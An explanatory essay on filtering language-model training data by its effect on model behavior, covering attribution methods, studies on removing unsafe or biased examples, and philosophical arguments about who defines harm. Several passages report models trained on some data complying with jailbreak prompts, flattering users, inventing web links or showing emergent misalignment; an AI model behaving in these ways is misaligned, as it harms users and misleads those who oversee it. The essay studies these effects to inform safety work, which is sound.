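# Who decides what counts as a harmful output when training data is filtered by model behavior

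## How a filter driven by model behavior works, and where someone has to choose

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, they run the program over an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) so that it gets better at predicting the next word. During fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers, which turns it into an assistant. In both stages, they make many small changes to the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given piece of text. A low loss means that the model treats the text as likely.

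A model learns bad behavior as well as good from its training examples, so developers filter them. A content filter removes training data because of what the text says. The crudest version is a blocklist, which deletes any page containing a forbidden word. A more refined version uses a guardrail model, which a developer has trained to label text as safe or unsafe, usually under the developer's own list of harms. A behavior-driven filter instead removes training data because of its estimated effect on the trained model's behavior.

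These approaches can disagree about the same example. Alpaca is a widely used set of instructions and answers that nobody compiled to do harm. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked Alpaca examples by how damaging they were and fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 ranked most damaging. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from 3.5% to 39%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 ranked safest brought it to 0%. The damaging features in such data are hard to spot on the surface, according to the paper, so a filter that checks only the text would probably keep these examples. A content filter may well also delete an abusive request followed by a polite refusal, even though that example teaches the model to refuse.

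There is a technical case for filtering by behavior, but someone has to decide which behavior is harmful. A written definition is not enough because the method runs on sample outputs. Someone also has to choose those samples, the questions used to elicit them from the model, and the instrument that grades them. People disagree about all of these choices, and the disagreement is easy to miss because the choices are part of what looks like an engineering procedure.

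### The filtering loop

In outline the procedure goes like this:

1. The developer puts a set of test prompts to a trained model, often many times each, since the answers vary from run to run.
2. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores outputs or documents as harmful or not, grades the answers. It works from a judge prompt, the written instructions and definition of harm that someone has given it.
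3. Answers that score above a threshold go into a collection of target outputs. This collection defines the behavior that the filter tries to remove.
4. An attribution method gives each training example an influence score, an estimate of how much that example contributed to the target outputs.
5. The developer ranks the examples by score and removes the top K, where K is a number the developer picks.
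6. The developer trains the model again on what remains.
7. The developer puts test prompts to the new model, and the judge model grades the answers. If the harmful share has fallen, the filter has worked, at least by that judge's count.

If the same judge model picks the targets at the start and grades the result at the end, any kind of harm it misses will be absent from both the target set and the final measurement. Judge models also do not always apply the definition they receive.

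The first two steps can be small in scale. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study from Goodfire, a company that works on the internals of neural networks, used 120 prompts from a collection of real chat logs. Researchers drew 100 answers to each prompt from versions of the open model OLMo 2 and had GPT-5-mini grade them. The resulting 12,000 graded answers per version and setting cover only 120 prompts.

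Step 4 is the hard one technically. The direct way to learn what a training example contributed is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, call this leave-one-out evaluation and note that it is prohibitively expensive. Even a well-known approximation to it needs hundreds of training runs. Attribution methods therefore estimate the answer without retraining. Jiao and colleagues write such a method as a function

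$$\tau(D, D_{ref}, \theta) = S$$

where $D$ is the training set, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $S$ is a list with one score per training example. The remaining input, $D_{ref}$, is the reference set: often outputs that the model has produced, or examples of the behavior of interest. In a harm filter, the target outputs fill that place. It follows from the form of the function that no training example has an influence score of its own. It has one only relative to a target set, and a different target set gives a different list of scores.

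### Three ways to score a training example

Two of the common methods use gradients. The gradient of the loss on a piece of text is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Here $g_z$ is the gradient on a training example $z$, and $g_T$ is the gradient on the target outputs.

Influence functions come from statistics. The score is

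$$I(z) = g_T^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. With $N$ training examples, deleting $z$ and retraining should change the loss on the target outputs by roughly $I(z)/N$. A large positive score therefore marks an example whose removal would make the target outputs less likely. The derivation assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that the deletion is a small nudge. Neither assumption holds exactly for a large language model, and deleting thousands of examples at once is not a small nudge.

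The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has about $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so in practice everyone approximates it.

Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out and takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\cos(g_T, g_z) = \frac{g_T \cdot g_z}{\|g_T\| \, \|g_z\|}$$

One training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_z$, which changes the loss on the target outputs by about $-\eta \, g_T \cdot g_z$. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $z$ also makes the model more likely to produce the target outputs. Dividing the dot product by the gradients' lengths keeps examples from ranking high just because their gradients are unusually large. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value suggests that the example pushes the model away from the behavior.

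A probe scores training examples without parameter gradients. It uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The probe is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a trait or behavior. One simple way to find this direction is to average the activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. If $v$ is the direction and $h_z$ is a vector built from the activations on a training example, the score is again a cosine, $\cos(v, h_z)$. Goodfire represents both the change in behavior and each training example as activation vectors, compares them this way, then checks the match by editing the dataset and retraining. The check matters because a high cosine shows only that the example resembles the behavior inside the model, not that it caused the behavior.

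Researchers have not settled on one method for tracing model behavior to training data. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* says that gradient-based methods such as influence functions have better theoretical grounding but need too much compute at large scale, while methods that compare internal representations scale well but usually rely on representations not designed for attribution. It proposes training an encoder specifically for attribution. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* adds that parameter gradients are noisy as well as compute-intensive, and uses activations and their gradients to link harmful outputs to training data. Each of these methods needs someone to supply the target, so the differences between them matter less for the question of who decides what counts as harmful.

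### A toy example

A model with two parameters is enough to show the dependence. Suppose it has three training examples, A, B and C, with the gradients in the table below, and that the target gradient is (1, 0) for insulting answers and (0, 1) for careless medical advice. The last three columns give the cosine between each example's gradient and the gradient for insulting answers, for careless medical advice, and for a target set that mixes the two equally.

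| Training example | Gradient | Insults (1, 0) | Medical advice (0, 1) | Equal mix (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| B | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With the same data, model and formula, a developer who removes one example deletes A when the targets are insults, B when they are bad medical advice, and C when the target set is mixed. C does not rank first on either of the single-behavior lists.

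The result also depends on where the developer sets the cutoff. A developer who removes two examples will delete C whatever the target, and the target determines only whether A or B is the other one. If the developer instead uses a threshold of 0.75, filtering with the insult target removes one example, and filtering with the mixed target removes all three.

### How well it works on real models

Pan and colleagues carried out the whole loop on models of realistic size in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, first released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They object that moderation classifiers, the guardrail models and similar tools that label text, take a lot of computation to train and recognize only the categories their developers listed in advance. Attribution needs just a small set of unsafe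 target examples, which may come from user reports or from manual inspection of the model's outputs.

In an unsafe answer of several hundred words, however, most of the words are harmless. These stop words and ordinary facts blur the signal from the few words that make the answer unsafe. Pan and colleagues first dealt with this by replacing the model's own outputs in the target set with unsafe examples that a guardrail model had flagged and that had passed a human check. The 2026 version adds Denoised Representation Attribution, which reduces the contribution of neutral words on both sides of the comparison.

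The stand-ins are a sensible fix, but they bring the guardrail model's list of harms back into a method whose advantage was not needing one. Human checkers can reject false alarms, but they cannot add a harm the guardrail model missed unless they also review what it didn't flag.

Pan and colleagues report that the 2026 method clearly improves on earlier attribution methods and beats the best existing tools, most of them moderation classifiers, at filtering jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and detecting gender bias. The first version describes such a comparison in more detail. The team mixed unsafe examples into ordinary chat data, fine-tuned two open models on the mixture, used each filter to pick 100 examples to remove, and retrained. The table gives the figures for one of the models, Llama-3-8B, with unsafe examples from the XSTest-Response dataset.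 OpenAI's moderation tool, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are classifiers, and GradSafe flags text by the gradients it produces in a model.

| Filter | Unsafe examples among the 100 removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| OpenAI moderation | 19 | 25% |
| GradSafe | 45 | 25% |
| WildGuard | 59 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57 | 50% |
| Attribution | 57 | 5% |

In the last two rows, Llama Guard 3 and the attribution method caught the same number of unsafe examples. Yet retraining after filtering with Llama Guard 3 changed nothing, while retraining after filtering with the attribution method nearly eliminated the behavior. This difference is the study's best evidence for filtering by effect, and it is what one would expect if a few examples cause most of the behavior and attribution finds them.

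There were only 20 test prompts, though, so 5% is one harmful answer and 15% is three. OpenAI's tool caught a third as many unsafe examples as Llama Guard 3 but led to a safer model, so the results of individual retraining runs may depend a good deal on chance.

Results were weaker with unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a set drawn from real user conversations. Attribution found 51 of roughly 97 unsafe examples, and WildGuard found 46. After retraining, Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers to 86.7% of the test prompts, down from 93.3% without a filter. The same model fine-tuned on the ordinary chat data alone reached 66.7%, so the unsafe examples the filter missed, about half of the total, were enough to preserve most of the increase in harmful answers. The other model, Gemma-2-9B, fell from 90% to 66.7%, below the 83.3% it reached on ordinary data alone. Removing the planted unsafe examples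 cannot by itself explain that drop. Either some of the 48 ordinary examples that the filter also deleted contributed to the harmful answers, or the result is partly luck.

For gender bias, the team added 150 biased pairs of biography and occupation to 10,000 ordinary ones, so they made up about 1.5% of the training set. The team then measured how much more often the model correctly identified physicians when the biography was a man's. In Llama-3-8B, this gap was 0.04 without the biased pairs and 0.16 with them. The attribution filter deleted 100 pairs, 61 of them biased, which reduced the gap only to 0.14. A filter that compared texts by general similarity of meaning widened the gap to 0.28. The attribution filter worked better on Gemma-2-9B, where it brought the gap back down from 0.08 to 0.02.

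*DATE-LM*, which Pan also worked on, compares methods more broadly and is less favorable to attribution. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and tested how well a range of methods found them. They also tested the methods on selecting useful training data and tracing facts to their sources. No method did best across all the tests. In some applications, a plain language-model classifier matched or beat attribution, and Jiao and colleagues ask when attribution is necessary.

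They also built a harder version of the filtering test, in which the ordinary data includes refusals of toxic requests. This version is more realistic, because developers deliberately add such refusals to make models safer. The attribution methods scored substantially lower on it. A filter that mistakes these refusals for harmful data deletes examples that teach a model to refuse.

The experiments suggest that classifiers work well when the harm matches a category they were trained on. Pan and colleagues explain WildGuard's higher detection scores on XSTest-Response by that dataset's similarity to WildGuard's training data. Attribution is more useful where no suitable classifier exists, as with biased biographies. But in those cases there is also no published list of harms to dispute, and whoever picks the target examples defines harm by what those examples have in common.

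### An early filter built on hand-written sentences

Defining harm by sample sentences predates the current attribution methods. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, including a sentence typical of white supremacist writing. They added each phrase after the opening of each document in a 366-gigabyte web corpus and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compute $\log p(t \mid d)$, the log-probability of phrase $t$ following document $d$. A document that made a phrase likely presumably expressed similar views. The researchers removed every document whose highest score across the phrases exceeded −4.0, which cut the dataset by 3.7%.

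By the definitions above, this is still a content filter, because it scores what a document says, not what training on it does to a model. But it includes most of the steps in the later loop: the trigger phrases serve as target outputs, a model scores the documents, someone sets a threshold, and the team retrained and measured behavior afterwards. Models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text at their worst than models trained on unfiltered or blocklisted data, but performed slightly less well on standard language tests.

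Ngo and colleagues also had eleven evaluators, all from their own company, Cohere, label a sample of documents. Of those the filter proposed to remove, the evaluators labeled 9.43% harmful and 83.16% harmless, or almost nine harmless documents for every harmful one. Another 5.86% discussed sensitive topics without endorsing anything harmful, or argued against the harmful view. The filter did concentrate harmful documents, since only 0.66% of those it would keep were harmful.

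The team tried to take people out of the first step by generating trigger phrases automatically. The generated phrases were gibberish and surfaced nothing useful, so the filter still depended on sentences the researchers wrote themselves. They saw an advantage in this, because other people could write phrases that suited their own values. They also saw that someone could use the same method to remove a political opponent's speech from the training data.

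### The choices

Each stage of the loop leaves something open that the mathematics does not settle. A person, a company or a regulator has to decide:

- Which behavior to remove. Ngo and colleagues chose racism, jingoism and hate speech because these themes are common in news articles, which web datasets contain in abundance. Their phrases about politics turned out to surface harmful text better than their phrases about sexism or homophobia, so even a chosen harm may get uneven treatment.
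- Which test prompts to use. A harm that none of the prompts draws out never reaches the judge model.
- Which target outputs to keep, and in what proportions. In the toy example, mixing two behaviors equally moved C from second place to first.
- Which judge model scores the answers. Ngo and colleagues compared their filter with Perspective, an automated toxicity scorer, and found that Perspective did not flag most of what their filter removed. They still used Perspective to measure how toxic the retrained models were.
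- What the judge prompt says. It can count a history of racism as harmful or as exposition, and it can treat rudeness as a harm or leave it alone.
- Where to set the threshold. A lower one catches more harm and also more of the writing that merely resembles it.
- How much to remove. Pan and colleagues took out 100 examples in their first experiments, fewer than the 150 biased pairs they had planted, so even a perfect ranking would have left a third of those pairs behind.
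- Whether to delete or relabel. A developer can drop an example altogether, or keep the request and write a better answer to it. A developer can also leave the text in place and weaken its effect during training, which preserves the material for other uses.

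## Whether harm can be measured without a value judgment

An engineer could grant that someone has to make all these choices and still hold that the filter itself is neutral. Whoever writes a content filter's list of forbidden topics imposes a morality on the data. A behavior-driven filter needs no such list, as Pan and colleagues stress, because it traces a bad output back to the training data that caused it. Whether an example contributed to an output is a question of fact, and engineers can check the answer by retraining the model.

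This neutral view is appealing because a filter based on effects could catch what no list of topics would. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text generated by another model with that trait, although the text never mentions it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that attribution worked inconsistently, depending on the model and the trait, and that removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) worked much better than removing whole examples. But this inconsistency is a limit of current methods that better ones might overcome, and it doesn't make the question a moral one.

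The view that harm can be measured without a value judgment looks strongest when nobody names a bad output in advance. Goodfire took random user prompts and random training examples, compared how the model's answers had changed with what each example rewarded, and sorted the results into clusters. One cluster was compliance with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method that forecasts what a model will learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. The forecasts closely matched what models learned, with an R² of 0.9. In Dolci, an open set of about 260,000 pairs, the method found invented web links, flattery of people who ask nonsensical physics questions, and a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. Probably nobody would have put that genre on a list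 of forbidden topics.

### What attribution leaves out

Goodfire's clustering surfaced compliance with harmful requests, but it also surfaced changes in formatting and wordier greetings. All of these are effects of training, and the similarity scores don't distinguish the harmful ones from the rest. A person looked at the clusters and judged one of them concerning, so identifying the harm still required a value judgment.

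Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the research paper behind the forecasting method, planted five traits in training data and then tried to suppress them. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance and a habit of bringing goblins into answers. One of their techniques replaces the training reward $r$ with

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

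where $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With the sign reversed, the same formula teaches the trait. Bhalla and colleagues are open about this division of roles: the tool shows which concepts the data would teach, and the user decides which of them the model may learn.

Goodfire's main filtering experiment also started from a list of harms. To build its probe, the company had another model write 8,000 prompts in 20 categories of harmful behavior, then kept the 150 that drew out the behavior it wanted to trace. Even testing an attribution method requires someone to decide what is bad. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* points out that real-world data has no known ground truth, so researchers plant "problematic" examples and check whether the method finds them.

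Attribution can therefore show, when it works, that an example caused an output. It cannot show that the output was bad.

### A word that describes and judges

Perhaps an engineer could measure the badness of an output too. The usual label, "harmful", looks like what philosophers call a thick concept, one that combines description with evaluation, though it sounds more factual than "bad". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish", which is used to condemn an act but applies only if the person put themselves first. Calling an answer harmful likewise describes its effects on people and counts those effects against it. The label seems to justify deletion because it includes that evaluation.

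Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some evaluative words, such as "rude," apply whenever a certain factual description is met. Anyone who accepts that a remark causes offense by indicating a lack of respect must, to be consistent, also accept that it is rude. If "harmful" worked like this, an engineer could determine whether an output was harmful by measuring its effects, without making a separate value judgment.

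The common reply applies the same inference to "lewd", a word that carries values many people reject: "This is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a way." Many people accept the premise but don't condemn the display. Philosophers still argue over whether the reply succeeds, because someone who won't say "lewd" may be like someone who admits that a fruit is a dried plum but won't call it a prune. Either way, a developer could build a very accurate detector of overt sexual displays, and its accuracy would not be a reason to delete what it found.

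### Harm, offense and wrongdoing

Safety labels often fail to distinguish harm, offense and wrongdoing, which philosophers of law treat as separate concepts. Feinberg (1988), in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, contrasts harm with offense, which covers states such as shock, disgust and revulsion. According to Feinberg, a person suffers harm in the usual legal sense only when someone invades one of their interests, roughly the things in which they have a stake. An earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense but doesn't invade anyone's interests. Harm also differs from wrongdoing. An accurate news report may harm a corrupt official by ending their career without wronging them, and a malicious rumor that nobody believes wrongs its target but may not harm them.

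Feinberg allowed the state to punish some conduct that is merely offensive, but on narrow terms. According to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5*, two of his conditions are that the conduct violates someone's rights and that it causes a mental state everyone dislikes. He also considered how easily people could avoid the conduct. The fish stories would probably not qualify. They are disgusting, and Goodfire calls the cluster "very unwelcome", but it's hard to say whose interests they set back, and the model writes them only for people who ask.

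The five training examples that Goodfire's probe ranked as most responsible for harmful compliance were mostly crude or sexual comedy. Two mocked or degraded real people, who might reasonably complain. The other three were about television characters, a pirate captain and Shrek. A defender of the neutral view can fairly say that the filter removed the Shrek story because of what it taught the model, and that nobody had to judge the story itself harmful. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked examples did cut the rate of responses that a judge model scored as harmful by 63%. But if the judge model scores disgusting responses as harmful, the filter will find the examples that cause them just as efficiently. An example that rewards the model for refusing to write a sarcastic critique of a children's show ranked near the bottom, so the filter would not remove it.

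A precise definition of harm might keep offense out. The standard one is the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states in terms of possible worlds. Event $e$ is harmful overall for a person $S$ if and only if

$$W_S(\text{without } e) > W_S(\text{with } e)$$

where $W_S$ is how well things go for $S$, and "without $e$" means the closest possible world in which $e$ does not happen. This resembles what attribution asks about a training example: take it away and see what changes.

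An engineer needs a theory of well-being to fill in $W_S$, and De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the account only appears neutral between such theories. The comparison also gives odd results. Suppose a chatbot writes a fraudulent email for a scammer who would otherwise have copied an equally effective one from a website. The victim would have lost the same amount of money either way, so on this account the chatbot's answer did not harm the victim.

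Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, handle such cases by defining an event as harmful, roughly, if it causes someone's utility to fall below a default level. People may disagree about the right default, for example over whether a doctor who euthanizes a patient in great pain does harm, and Beckers and colleagues regard that as a feature of their definition. This is sensible, but the formula can't be applied until someone chooses a default. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, goes further and treats the harm principle as shorthand for a systematic moral and political theory.

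The standard account is also disputed. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that the account fails in most ordinary cases because it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off.

All of these definitions also require someone who is made worse off, and a text alone doesn't identify that person. Goodfire describes a prompt from someone supposedly writing a thriller who asks for a description of illegally converting a handgun to fully automatic fire. The same answer gives a novelist descriptive detail and a gun owner instructions. A training example affects people less directly, because it reaches them only through a model that will serve both kinds of user. A harm score for a text is at best an average over readers and uses that someone has to imagine.

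### Inductive risk

Defenders of the neutral view can concede that choosing what counts as a bad output is a value judgment and still argue that the measurement that follows can be neutral. Empiricist philosophers had long said the same about a scientist's choice of research problem. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, mentions their reply and then offers an argument that it doesn't answer.

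Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner notes that testing a drug for a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires more certainty than testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and it arises every time a filter labels a document.

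Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe for every use will fail either the physician or the veterinarian. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports the probability, the physician and the veterinarian can each decide whether it is high enough for their patients.

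Rudner had anticipated this move. To report that the probability is $p$, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is $p$, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to the probabilistic view. He added that the view bears no resemblance to ordinary science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without stating their degree of confirmation. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, later defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An engineer who reports "high risk" instead of 0.73 has already chosen a threshold for what counts as high.

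The objection that matters most for filters comes from Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which examines the judgments scientists make before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin. Pathologists classified the same rat liver slides at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and arrived at different tumor counts. The seven pathologists of 1990 couldn't agree and settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls them all harmless. Douglas concludes that scientists take risks at this stage that public decision-makers never get to weigh. People who label borderline texts for a harm classifier make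 the same kind of judgment, and whoever later receives the classifier's probabilities can't see how the labelers resolved those cases.

### Engineers score, others set the threshold

Jeffrey's division of labor still has a counterpart here, in which engineers would estimate the probability that each item is harmful and someone else would choose the threshold for removal. The system in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts the probability that fine-tuning on a dataset will produce each of several kinds of misbehavior. It flags any kind whose probability exceeds a benign baseline, and a classifier then removes the rows that show it. The division is technically feasible because an outside body could replace the baseline with its own cutoff.

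That body would need a way to choose. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is harmful, $C_r$ the cost of removing a harmless item and $C_k$ the cost of keeping a harmful one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the item has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_r$, and keeping it has an expected cost of $p\,C_k$. Removal is the cheaper choice when

$$p\,C_k > (1-p)\,C_r$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_k}$$

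This is a special case of Jeffrey's criterion for choosing between two actions, which is whether the difference in their value, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis and summed, is positive. Only how many times worse one mistake is than the other matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 documents. The estimated probability of harm is 0.02 for 600 of them, 0.2 for 200, 0.6 for 120 and 0.9 for 80. If the estimates are right, about 196 documents are harmful. The table shows the expected results for three cost ratios.

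| $C_r : C_k$ | Threshold | Documents removed | Harmless ones removed | Harmful ones kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:9 | 0.1 | 400 | 216 | 12 |
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 200 | 56 | 52 |
| 4:1 | 0.8 | 80 | 8 | 124 |

All three policies use the same probabilities, and each is the best of the three under its own judgment of how bad it is to keep a harmful document compared with losing a harmless one. Someone who thinks the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second will remove five times as many documents as someone who thinks the second is four times as bad as the first.

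The rule can also be used to infer a value judgment from a decision to remove documents. Evaluators labeled only 9.43% of Ngo and colleagues' proposed removals harmful, so removing the whole batch makes sense only to someone who thinks that keeping a harmful document is at least 9.6 times as bad as losing one of the others. That may be true, but a developer who removes such a batch has made that judgment, knowingly or not.

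The rule assumes that losses add up from one item to the next, which is doubtful for training data, where a thousand similar examples may teach a behavior that none would teach alone. A more serious problem is that the rule needs probabilities, and an influence score isn't one. A cosine of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance that an example is harmful. Guardrail models do output probabilities, but those have to be calibrated, so that about 30% of the items given a probability of 0.3 turn out to be harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used the guardrail model WildGuard to measure harmfulness in a study of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data starts to behave badly in general. WildGuard correctly labeled all the training examples harmful, but its probabilities were not calibrated for the task.

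Engineers need human-labeled examples to calibrate a score, and the people who label them disagree. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 200 examples after removing suspect ones, chosen either by a numerical criterion or by a human rater who reviewed each flagged example. Only the version based on human review beat the original model in both evaluations of how well it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. When a second rater audited the same examples, the two raters agreed only partly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

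The probability that a document is harmful is also ambiguous, because people don't agree on what counts as a harmful document in the way that Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian agree on what counts as a vaccine free of active virus. A score of 0.5 might mean that the engineers are unsure of the document's effects, or that everyone knows the effects and half the raters object to them. In the second case the rule doesn't apply, because it assumes that one side is making a mistake.

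The division of labor can work if the engineers stick to plain descriptions of model behavior. They could estimate the probability that keeping an example raises the rate of overdose recommendations by at least one percentage point. But someone else then has to choose the description and decide how bad it is to wrongly keep an example compared with wrongly removing one, which is a much bigger job than setting a threshold.

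### If there are moral facts

A moral realist might find this conclusion premature. Realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Franco recounts that philosophers have linked the ideal of value-free science to the opposite view, that value judgments only express attitudes and can't be true or false. If realism is correct, the claim that a document is harmful may be true, including the value judgment it contains. When raters split evenly on that claim, half of them are wrong, and a probability of 0.5 can express uncertainty about which half.

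That would justify the threshold rule in principle, but engineers would still need correctly labeled examples to calibrate it against, and realism doesn't supply them. Two people can both be realists and still disagree about whether sexual comedy is harmful.

Someone can also be right about harm without having the authority to act on that judgment. A surgeon may be right that an operation would help a patient and still need the patient's consent. When informed people continue to disagree about what is harmful, some philosophers treat the disagreement itself as a reason to consult the public. There may be moral facts about authority too, as a realist can reply, but realism implies only that there is a correct answer to the question of who should decide. A separate argument is needed to show that it is the developer, the legislature or the people the model affects.

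## The case for letting developers or lawmakers decide

The developer is the obvious candidate because few companies release a model together with its training data, so hardly anyone else can run the filter. Developers also see failures first, in complaints and chat logs, and can retrain a model without waiting for a vote. If the product hurts someone, customers and courts will expect the company that sold it to answer for the harm.

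OpenAI acts on a version of this view. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, as the "clear public framework" that increasingly capable systems need. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Businesses that build on the models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users give instructions within the limits set by OpenAI and the business. OpenAI also says it doesn't want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few", but under this arrangement it sets the outer boundaries.

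Being able to run a filter is a weak reason for letting someone decide what it targets, because knowing what caused an output doesn't settle whether it is harmful. Speed and responsibility are better reasons. When a model starts recommending overdoses, someone has to act quickly, and it helps if they will be held responsible for mistakes.

### From a usage policy to a list of harms

A company's working definition of harm often begins as a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with a product. Meta's policy for its Llama models, for instance, forbids using them for the unlicensed practice of medicine, law or finance. A guardrail model can't apply that rule as written, because it classifies a piece of text and not the user, so the rule has to be turned into categories of text.

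Llama Guard 3, Meta's guardrail model, has 14 hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. The closest to the rule about unlicensed practice is "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice. A rule about who may practice a profession has thus become a label for what a text contains. That may be a reasonable precaution in a chatbot, where the label can trigger a warning, but it is a cruder way to choose target outputs. A developer who collected every output with that label and traced them back to the training data would be looking for the examples that teach a model to give medical advice, including good medical advice.

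Other developers inherit such categories when they use a guardrail model to pick their targets, as Pan and colleagues did. Thirteen of Llama Guard 3's categories follow a list from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds benchmarks. Meta added one for code interpreters. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark for chatbots, grades systems on 12 hazards, which are Meta's categories without code interpreters or a separate heading for elections. A shared list makes products comparable and is harder for one company to bend to its own interests, but developers who adopt it also adopt its omissions. Goodfire found that the Dolci training data would teach a model to flatter and to invent web links. Neither list has a category for these behaviors, so a developer who treats the list as complete will never target them.

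### The Model Spec

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reorganized the Spec around five general values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America summarized harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said it intended the section on staying within bounds to cover every reason its models should refuse a request.

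The change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model or a reader doesn't learn from them how to handle hard cases.

This would be a serious gap for a filter, because a judge prompt is needed most for borderline outputs. For example, human agency counts in favor of the fish stories in Dolci, because users ask for them, and it's not clear that harm minimization counts against them at all. If OpenAI built a behavior-driven filter on the Spec, its staff would have to settle that case and thousands of others in a judge prompt, and the five values would leave them considerable discretion.

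Publishing the values still helps, because outsiders can hold the company to them. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully meet the new Spec and that it is still exploring ways to train the principles into them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters. But outsiders can compare the Spec only with the model's answers, not with the list of deleted examples.

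### Private power and the case of Grok

The main objection to developer control is that nobody chose the developers. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, raises this objection in an explainer on how companies build text generators. Developers decide what to filter out, how much toxicity to accept, whose perspectives to include, and who labels the data under what instructions. Mozilla cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that fine-tuning aligned its GPT-3 model with the preferences of "a specific group of people" and not with human values at large.

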